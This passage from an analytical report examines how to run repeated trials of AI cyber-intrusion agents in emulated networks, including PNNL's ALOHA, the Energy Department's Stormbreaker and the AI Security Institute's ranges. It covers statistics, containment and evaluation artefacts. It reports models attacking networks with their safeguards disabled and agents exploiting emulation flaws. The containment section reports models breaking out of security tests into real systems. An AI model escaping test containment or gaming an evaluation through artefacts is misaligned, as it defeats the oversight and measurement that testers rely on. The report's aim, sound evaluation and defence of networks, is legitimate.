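The water-plant test used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counts among its most capable models. A newer model would probably do better if it did not refuse the task. Truong told IT Brew that future models might refuse to carry out attacks even for approved research, in which case laboratories would have to make arrangements with the models' suppliers. In a scored trial, a refusal would look like a failure unless the experimenters recorded it separately.

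### How ALOHA judges success

ALOHA itself checks whether each step has worked. This lets it recover from errors without waiting for a person, but it is a weak way to measure success. If ALOHA misjudged 2 per cent of steps, a 100-step attack would have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one misjudged step (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A new defence may seem to have blocked a step that ALOHA wrongly marks as failed. If ALOHA wrongly marks a step as successful, it may try to continue from a machine it never reached.

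Experimenters could avoid this by scoring the attack separately, which SCEPTRE makes possible by recording the simulator's own readings. At a water plant, for example, they could check whether a pump actually stopped. PNNL does not mention any such independent check.

ALOHA's ability to change its approach also makes defences harder to test. Suppose an attack succeeds in 70 per cent of runs on the original network. After the defenders add a firewall rule, a single failed run would be weak evidence that the rule works, because 30 per cent of runs would fail even if the rule were useless. Four failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, because with a useless rule that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

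An agent may also take a different route on a second run. This helps find gaps in the defences, because real attackers adapt too, but it makes runs harder to compare. To avoid that problem, *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the laboratories, kept the attacker's script fixed and had language models propose the defences. It reports a success rate for 1,782 attempts.

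PNNL has published no comparable figures. Anthropic mentions "one of the runs", so there was more than one, but neither organisation gives the number of runs or the share that succeeded. PNNL reports that the researchers used ALOHA to strengthen the plant's defences but does not say whether the new defences stopped the attack.

The test is good evidence that a language model can rebuild a long attack from a description and recover from some failures. It is weaker evidence about AI intrusion agents, because the description gives ALOHA much of the plan, while an intrusion agent would have to find its own way through the network.

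The public accounts also do not identify the software that ran the plant's network. CALDERA only carries out the attack, and Anthropic calls the plant a "cyber-physical model", which could include real equipment. Any real equipment would affect how easily the laboratory could repeat the test. A hundred three-hour runs would take 12.5 days one after another. Copies of a fully virtual plant could run at the same time, but a plant with real pumps and controllers could probably support only one run at a time.

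The PNNL team also wants to use ALOHA to check whether a software patch has fixed a flaw. Truong would like to release ALOHA as open source, but Willis is more cautious because the laboratory would first have to approve the release. The researchers also have to work out how to prevent criminals from using it.

### From Mjölnir to Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker grew out of the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which was built to test attacks on AI models rather than attacks by them. The Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore launched Mjölnir in April 2026. Utilities and technology companies upload a model they use to plan or run the grid. Mjölnir then measures how easily an attacker could make the model behave incorrectly or reveal private data (CESER, 2026). For example, a tester might slightly alter the temperature readings that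 a model uses to forecast electricity demand, then measure how much the forecast changes.

Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. Utilities can use it to test how well an AI system helps with defence, or what it could do for an attacker. CESER (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot answer these questions because they give different models the same fixed tasks and vary only the model. An agent's results also depend on its system instructions, the user's prompts, any written guidance on particular skills, its tools and the environment it works in.

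Stormbreaker has two main methods for studying these effects. The first is configuration transfer, in which testers change one or more components and measure the difference. Suppose a utility wants an agent to work out why a circuit breaker opened. Testers run the agent 20 times with a tool that decodes DNP3 messages and 20 times without it. If the agent finds the cause in 16 runs with the tool and 6 without it, the tool clearly matters, and the agent would probably do badly at a utility without one.

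Testing every combination of two versions of each of the six components (the model and the five others) takes 1,280 runs, at 20 runs for each of the 64 combinations. Changing one component at a time takes only seven configurations and 140 runs, but it can miss effects that depend on more than one component. For instance, an instruction to check the DNP3 messages might help only if the agent also has the decoder.

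The second method, limit discovery, makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. An attacking agent might start with one protected network between it and an RTU, then face two, three and so on. The difficulty is that an agent may fail at an easy level by chance and succeed at a harder one. In this invented example, the tester runs each level once and stops at the first failure:

| Protected networks to cross | Agent's chance of success | Chance that the test stops here |
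|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% |
| 5 or more | Below 20% | 8% |

About a quarter of such tests would stop at one or two networks, although the agent can usually cross two. A better test would repeat every level and define the limit as the hardest level at which the agent succeeds in at least half its runs, which is three networks here. CESER does not explain how Stormbreaker defines failure or how many times it repeats each level.

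CESER's announcements do not name any models tested on Mjölnir or Stormbreaker, or give run counts or results. They describe the test environments only as power systems and industrial control systems, and do not identify any emulation software. Neither CESER nor Livermore appears to have published these details since. The design addresses a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, but outsiders cannot yet judge how well it works.

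Organisations can request a demonstration of Stormbreaker through AI-FORTS, a CESER programme. CESER's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists better methods for evaluating AI-enabled attacks among the programme's aims. AI-FORTS also funds work at Sandia National Laboratories. In Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, a manager at the laboratory promises to use language models and "AI-enhanced emulated testbeds" to help people protect the grid. So far there seems to be only a funding announcement, with no published results.

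### Learning agents in Sandia's tools

No public work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a language-model intrusion agent running in minimega, phenix, FIREWHEEL or SCEPTRE, though the laboratories may have unpublished work of this kind. The closest examples are two projects at other national laboratories. Both projects train defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually learns to prefer those that earn higher scores.

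Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Cyberwheel* trains its defenders in a simulation that can represent up to 10,000 computers. The simulation lists each computer's operating system, services and known flaws. An attacker's technique succeeds if it suits the operating system and the stage of the attack, and if the computer has a flaw that the technique can exploit. The simulation checks these conditions without running any commands. The defender responds mainly by placing decoys.

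Version 2.0 of Cyberwheel can also recreate the network in FIREWHEEL, so a user can train a defender in the simulation and then test it on virtual machines. There, an attack might fail for reasons the simulation leaves out, such as a missing program. For these emulated tests, the Oak Ridge team uses only attackers that follow a set list of techniques. The tests are suitable for comparing defenders, but they do not test an attacker's ability to plan.

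Cyberwheel's published results come from the simulation. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) gives initial results for a defender that learned to place decoys in it. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes work on a simulated network of five computers, in which a language model designed the scoring rules.

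*Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used the simulation. The simulation does not directly show how a defence affects ordinary users, so the researchers had to assign a fixed penalty to each defensive action. An emulation with synthetic users like those Oak Ridge has built could measure the disruption directly.

In *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs*, Sahu, Paul and Macwan (2026) at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory built their training network in phenix and minimega. Their defender controls the routers and tries to divert an attacker from the working RTUs to decoys. GPT-4 writes the decoys' replies.

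The team did not finish training the defender in the emulated network. Each episode, or complete practice attempt, could take 15 to 20 minutes, and the team estimated that training would take weeks. Three weeks of continuous running would provide only about 1,500 to 2,000 episodes.

The reported results therefore come from a simulation. When a single agent controlled all the routers, the best defender needed an average of 14.6 steps to divert the attacker, compared with 30.4 for one that acted at random. On a congested network, the averages were 5.0 and 32.2. Surprisingly, congestion made the task much easier for the trained defender. Another defender has the same step count and score in both tests, which suggests a copying error. When each router had its own agent, the best average without congestion was 5.2 steps, but acting at random took only 6.7.

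The measure of the decoys' realism is also unreliable. It uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The team reports a final perplexity of 0.12, but by its own formula the value cannot be below 1. Even a valid low value would show only that the model predicted the reference text well, not that the decoys fooled an attacker.

The slow pace that stopped this training would matter less for testing a language-model agent, which does not need thousands of practice episodes on the network first. At 20 minutes each, 100 trials would take about 33 hours one after another, or less than four hours on ten copies of the network.

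## What repeated trials of AI intrusion agents would require

No US national laboratory appears to have published an AI intrusion agent's success rate over many trials. Other organisations have, using cyber ranges much smaller than Sandia's largest emulations. The best known of these ranges belong to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models.

### How evaluators run trials now

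AISI's range The Last Ones copies a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in six of its ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

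AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which copies the network of a fictional research company. Zorz (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The agent starts on an attacker's Linux machine with no passwords. To succeed, it must recover the administrator's password hash for the research department's Windows systems. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and Windows often accepts it in place of the password. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the agent to find.

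According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the safeguards that restrict hacking in public use. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Two academic studies from June 2026 used more varied networks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight company-like networks. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known hacking groups while another AI agent defended the network.

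| Trial | Network | Attempts | Length or budget | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 machines | 10 per model | 100 million tokens | None active | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Three groups of Windows domains | 12 per Astra model | Median 15.4 or 42.6 hours | Automatic protection, no staff | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed |
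| AgentCyberRange | 156 machines in 8 networks | 3 per system | Fixed number of steps | Decoys and antivirus software on some networks | Best system completed 31.7% of tasks inside the networks |
| Synthetic APTs | Two networks of roughly 15 to 20 machines | 20 in total | About 6 hours | AI defender | Attacker won 10 of 10 on one network and 0 of 10 on the other |

### Identical starts and separate copies

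Minimega's disk snapshots already discard whatever an intruder changes on a virtual machine, but some of a network's state may be stored elsewhere. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attacker against eight machines on Microsoft's cloud that were protected by Microsoft Defender, which keeps its alerts in an online service. Alerts from earlier runs raised the machines' risk ratings until Defender was shutting the attacker out almost immediately, and several consecutive runs produced hardly any data.

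Restoring the machines would not have solved this. The team added a clean-up after each experiment and seven automatic checks before the next, such as whether every machine was reachable and whether the login details still worked. Someone still had to unblock user accounts by hand. The Sandia and Texas A&M teams had a similar problem when Snort's counts carried over from one scan to the next. A laboratory running agent trials would have to reset its detectors, shared log servers and any notes the agent had saved, as well as the machines.

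Trials also need to run side by side, as some of AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy must have done. Half of the runs took at least 15.4 hours and none took less than 5.3, so they needed at least 124 hours in total. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the tests to 10–13 November, a period of at most 96 hours.

Sandia's tools can separate far more copies than this. Minimega has enough VLAN numbers for about 1,300 small offices, and SECURE ran up to 50 copies of its port-scanning experiment on one node, although more than ten could distort the results. But those copies contained cooperative users and fixed attacks. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether minimega's namespaces would stop an agent trying to get from one copy into another.

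### Windows domains and active defenders

Most companies manage their Windows computers with Active Directory, a central directory of users, machines and permissions. Intruders usually want control of the servers that run it, called domain controllers, because that control lets them log in almost anywhere. Zero Energy has three groups of domains, one each for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. The laboratories' largest published runs seem to have had no domains. MegaWin's desktops ran a trimmed edition of Windows, and the port-scanning study used Linux.

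Identical copies of a domain can run on separate VLANs without conflict. Resetting a domain is harder, because domain controllers copy changes to one another. If a builder restores one controller to an earlier state than the others, they may accept different passwords. Licences add to the cost. Microsoft sells Windows Server Datacenter by the processor core. A fully licensed node can run any number of server copies, but desktops need separate licences. Free evaluation copies of Windows Server expire after 180 days, so a builder who relied on them would have to keep rebuilding the range.

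Some Windows defences also work poorly on virtual machines. Credential Guard uses a hypervisor to protect login secrets from intruders, so running it on a virtual machine means putting one hypervisor inside another. Zorz reports that AISI had trouble with this on Zero Energy and turned the protection off. A minimega network could have the same problem. The absence of Credential Guard matters when the agent's goal is to obtain a hash, even though it does not protect every place where Windows stores hashes.

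Zero Energy had no staff or AI agent to respond to alerts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments probably now need active defenders, although defenders make trials more expensive and the results depend on their skill. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker captured every target on undefended networks of 6 and 30 machines, but none when AI defenders were present in the most effective arrangement.

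The same study tested a small defending model that can run on local hardware, which would suit a closed laboratory cluster. It matched a leading model on several networks. On a more complex company network, it detected the attacker ten times sooner than the leading model, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

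The laboratories have more experience with detection than with response. In SECURE's studies, Snort raised alerts but nobody acted on them. A programmer could write a phenix application that starts a defending agent in each trial. The experimenter would then have to report which defender ran and how long it had to prepare. Balassone's team gave theirs 30 minutes before the attack.

### Scoring and logging

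Zero Energy scores only whether the agent recovers the right hash. The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, also gives credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones along those steps, so evaluators can compare two agents even if neither finishes. In AgentCyberRange, a separate program checks each claimed success against evidence from the running machines.

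SCEPTRE offers something similar for power grids, because its simulator records how much load was lost. For an office network, experimenters could hide a file with different random contents in each trial and require the agent to return them. Reusing contents would be risky because an agent might look them up. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes agents that retrieved written solutions instead of solving the exercises themselves.

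Minimega can record network traffic from outside the virtual machines, where an intruder can't delete it. But much of the traffic on a well-protected network is encrypted, so experimenters also need each machine's own logs and a record of the agent's commands, all timestamped from the same clock. Storage could become a problem. Crussell's team collected over half a petabyte from about 10,000 short runs, or roughly 50 gigabytes each. At that rate, 700 trials would fill 35 terabytes, and trials that last for hours could produce much more.

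### Reaching a model from a closed cluster

The most capable models run on their developers' computers, but a cluster for testing attacks should have no general internet connection. A gateway could pass text between the agent and the model and block everything else. AISI gave the Zero Energy agents no internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A laboratory would also need the developer's permission to test a model without its usual safeguards.

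The alternative is to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, inside the cluster. Nobody can change or withdraw the model during the study, so other researchers can repeat the study exactly. However, open-weight models are less capable than the leading closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by mid-2026, was four to seven months behind them. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model from November 2025.

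*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint study by UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, similarly found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at attacking the same range. Kimi K3's developer was about to release it as an open-weight model. A laboratory could use open-weight models to develop its methods and reserve closed models for the final trials.

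Containment has to be stricter than in earlier botnet studies. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in summer 2026 several models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke out of their security tests and got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. An emulated network for agents should therefore contain no real passwords or keys, and the gateway should accept only requests to the model. The attacked machines should be full virtual machines instead of containers, and the agent should not be able to reach minimega's control connections. The laboratory should also test the barriers before the trials and be able to cut the power or the network connection without relying on the software under attack.

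### How many trials are enough

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually solves Zero Energy, but they don't show that it always will. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 74 to 100 per cent. On The Last Ones, the intervals are 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview and 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5. If two models each succeeded about half the time, their totals over ten attempts each would differ by at least three about 26 per cent of the time, so this result does not establish which model was better.

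For n independent trials of an agent with success rate p, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

If p is near 50 per cent, a margin of 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 385 trials.

Comparing two agents takes more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of trials for each agent is

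n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For rates of 30 and 40 per cent, this gives (1.322 + 0.565)²/0.01, or about 356 trials per agent and 712 in total. The table assumes ten hours per trial, 50 copies of the network running at once, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per agent | Total trials | Time on 50 copies | Model cost |
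|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | 20 | 10 hours | $3,400 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | 186 | Under 2 days | $31,000 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | 712 | About 6 days | $120,000 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,377 | 2,754 | About 23 days | $463,000 |

AISI's dozen runs were enough to show that the Astra models had overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a new firewall rule reducing an agent's success rate from 40 to 30 per cent, takes hundreds of trials. Defenders often need to know about effects of that size, because few measures stop an intruder completely on their own.

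### What limits the work

Fifty copies of a 50-endpoint network need 2,500 virtual machines at once. At 4 gigabytes of memory each, they would fit in the memory of about 20 of the nodes in Sandia's reference design, but processors are the tighter limit. If each machine has two virtual processors and at most two virtual processors share a core, they need about 80 nodes with 32 cores each. FIREWHEEL has booted 72,000 small Linux machines on 96 nodes, so 2,500 is a modest number for the laboratories' software, even if each machine is much larger.

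The model may be harder to supply. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so 50 such agents working at once would process about 66,000 tokens a second. Much of that is probably text the model rereads at each step. Runs can last longer than ten hours. If 356 trials of each Astra model matched that model's median time and cost on Zero Energy, the comparison would take 17 days on 50 copies and cost about $213,000.

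The time needed for expert review also limits the number of trials. If an expert spends two hours reading the record of each trial to check how the agent succeeded or failed, 712 trials need 1,424 hours, or about 36 working weeks. Another AI model could do the first reading, but people would still have to check a sample of its judgements.

Good networks are probably the scarcest resource. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. A laboratory can make 50 copies of a finished network in minutes, but testing an agent on copies does not show how it would do on a different network.

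### Separating the network from the agent

Balassone and colleagues found that the network can affect the outcome of a trial more than any other factor. In all ten experiments on their company network, the attacker took over between 2 and 12 machines. All ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held whichever hacking group the attacker imitated and whichever model defended. The overall success rate of 50 per cent is therefore an average that doesn't reflect the results on either network.

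To separate the two kinds of variation, researchers need several networks and several trials on each. Suppose they build K networks and run n trials on every one. If the agent's true success rate averages p and varies between networks with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the overall measured rate is

τ²/K + [p(1 − p) − τ²]/(Kn)

The first term comes from the choice of networks, and the second from random variation in the agent's results on each network. Running more trials on the same networks reduces only the second term, as extra replicates did in SECURE's command-and-control study.

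For example, suppose that p is 50 per cent and τ is 20 percentage points. Running 400 trials on a single network would estimate p for networks in general with a standard error of 20 points. Running 20 trials on each of 20 networks would reduce the standard error to 5 points. Running one trial on each of 400 networks would reduce it to 2.5 points, but nobody could tell whether an agent had failed because the network was hard or because the agent was unlucky.

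With 20 trials on each network, researchers can estimate τ. In this example, the 20 measured success rates would have a standard deviation of about 22.5 points. Chance alone would produce about 10.2 points, so the estimate of τ is √(22.5² − 10.2²), or about 20 points. To compare two agents, researchers should run both on the same 20 networks, which removes much of the effect of some networks being harder than others.

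FIREWHEEL's model components could generate such networks by changing the layout, software and passwords. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) used a simple version of this method to test defending agents. Before each of 134 attacks, the researchers randomly chose whether to include simulated users, which of two strategies the attacker would follow and which of three minor machines to remove. Each defender had about 30 attempts, with seven or eight for each combination of users and strategy. But removing a print server changes a network only slightly. Variants of one design probably share most of its weaknesses, so testing on them would underestimate τ among real companies.

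The emulation also adds variation, which a noise study with a scripted attack can measure. If a script that follows a working route succeeds in 98 of 100 runs, the emulation is causing about 2 per cent of runs to fail, and most of the variation in an agent's results on that network must come from the agent's choices. Researchers could also save the whole network halfway through an intrusion and start 20 new attempts from there to find out whether the agent's early or late decisions matter more.

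### Agents that work faster or slower than people

An emulated network runs in real time, but the time an agent takes to choose its next command depends on the model and the computers running it, so a time limit can affect a trial's result. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have become failures, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept at least half of its successes. A comparison of the two models would then have reflected speed as well as skill.

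Speed also changes what an agent encounters. On a network whose synthetic users work from nine to five, an agent that starts at nine in the morning and finishes in five hours runs entirely while they are at work. One that takes 42 hours spans two working days, which gives it more time to steal passwords as users log in but also gives them more time to notice it. Timing affects automated detection too, since an agent that happened to pause for 20 seconds between probes would never set off SECURE's Snort rule for scans.

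Overload can make these effects worse. Suppose one agent runs ten scanning tools at once and another runs one at a time. On a crowded node, the first agent's tools slow one another down and some time out, so the agent misses machines it would have found on a real network. The second agent is hardly affected. If ten copies of the first agent's trial share a node, each also slows the other nine, and the trials are no longer independent.

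The overload test therefore needs to use the busiest agent in the study. Experimenters should also assign agents to nodes at random, so that a slow node doesn't disadvantage only one of them. It would be better to keep the virtual machines running while the model generates a response than to pause them all. Pausing would cancel out a slow connection to the model, but it would also freeze the defenders and users, giving the agent an advantage that no real intruder has. With the machines running, experimenters could record how long each decision takes and repeat some trials with added delays to measure the effect of slower responses.

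### Artefacts and unexpected routes

An agent that adapts may exploit a flaw that exists only in the emulation. In Zero Energy, a router misconfiguration let the agents forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The trials therefore gave better evidence about moving through the network than about breaking into it. Thesis9 reports that the next version will separately test agents that start outside the network and agents that start with an existing foothold.

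It is sometimes unclear what counts as an artefact. In eight of Balassone and colleagues' ten experiments on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the program the defender used to manage the machines, and used it to control them. This is a fair result because real companies run such programs and intruders can take them over. Minimega's control program, miniccc, has no counterpart on a real network, so a success that relied on it should not count.

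Experimenters can deal with artefacts by tracing the route the agent took in every successful trial. If any route depends on a flaw in the emulation, they should fix the flaw and run the trials again. Deleting the affected trials or relabelling them as failures is not enough, because the agent might have found a legitimate route if the easier one had been closed. Artefacts can also make an agent fail, for example if a virtual network card stalls and the agent gives up on a server. These are harder to find because a failed trial leaves no successful route to examine.

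A related objection is that SECURE's step-by-step validation works only for known attacks, because researchers cannot check a route nobody has thought of. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Researchers could instead validate routes after the agent has found them. They could choose 20 successful trials at random and repeat the same steps on physical machines. If all 20 work, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of successes that are genuine runs from 83 to 100 per cent. To look for routes that fail in emulation but would work on physical machines, they would also have to run the agent on a physical copy of the network. Even 20 such trials would reveal a large difference. If the agent succeeded in 16 of them but in only 30 per cent of the emulated trials, the emulation would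 clearly be making the intrusion too hard.

### Would a commercial cloud do as well?

AISI obtained its results without a US national laboratory. It built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, which also rents out ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and enough hosting to run many copies at once. The 712 ten-hour trials would use 356,000 machine-hours. Renting the machines at an assumed 10 cents an hour would cost about $36,000, less than a third of the model's cost.

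A commercial range would probably be good enough for ordinary office networks, and for some it would be better. Many companies now manage logins through an online service, which Zero Energy did not include and an isolated cluster cannot easily copy. Commercial endpoint protection may also need its supplier's online service. However, Prinos and Brush found that Microsoft's service changed its automatic responses while they were using it, which is a serious problem for trials that are supposed to be identical.

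A laboratory can keep the same software for years and measure the load on every node, whereas a cloud customer usually can't see what else is running on the same hardware. Laboratories can also work with network descriptions that a utility would not want to give to a cloud company. Their clearest advantage is in trials that include industrial equipment, because SCEPTRE already connects emulated control networks to grid simulators and real controllers. Mythos Preview solved AISI's Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts. This shows that agents can complete more than one kind of range, but it doesn't measure how much power a town would lose if an agent attacked its grid.
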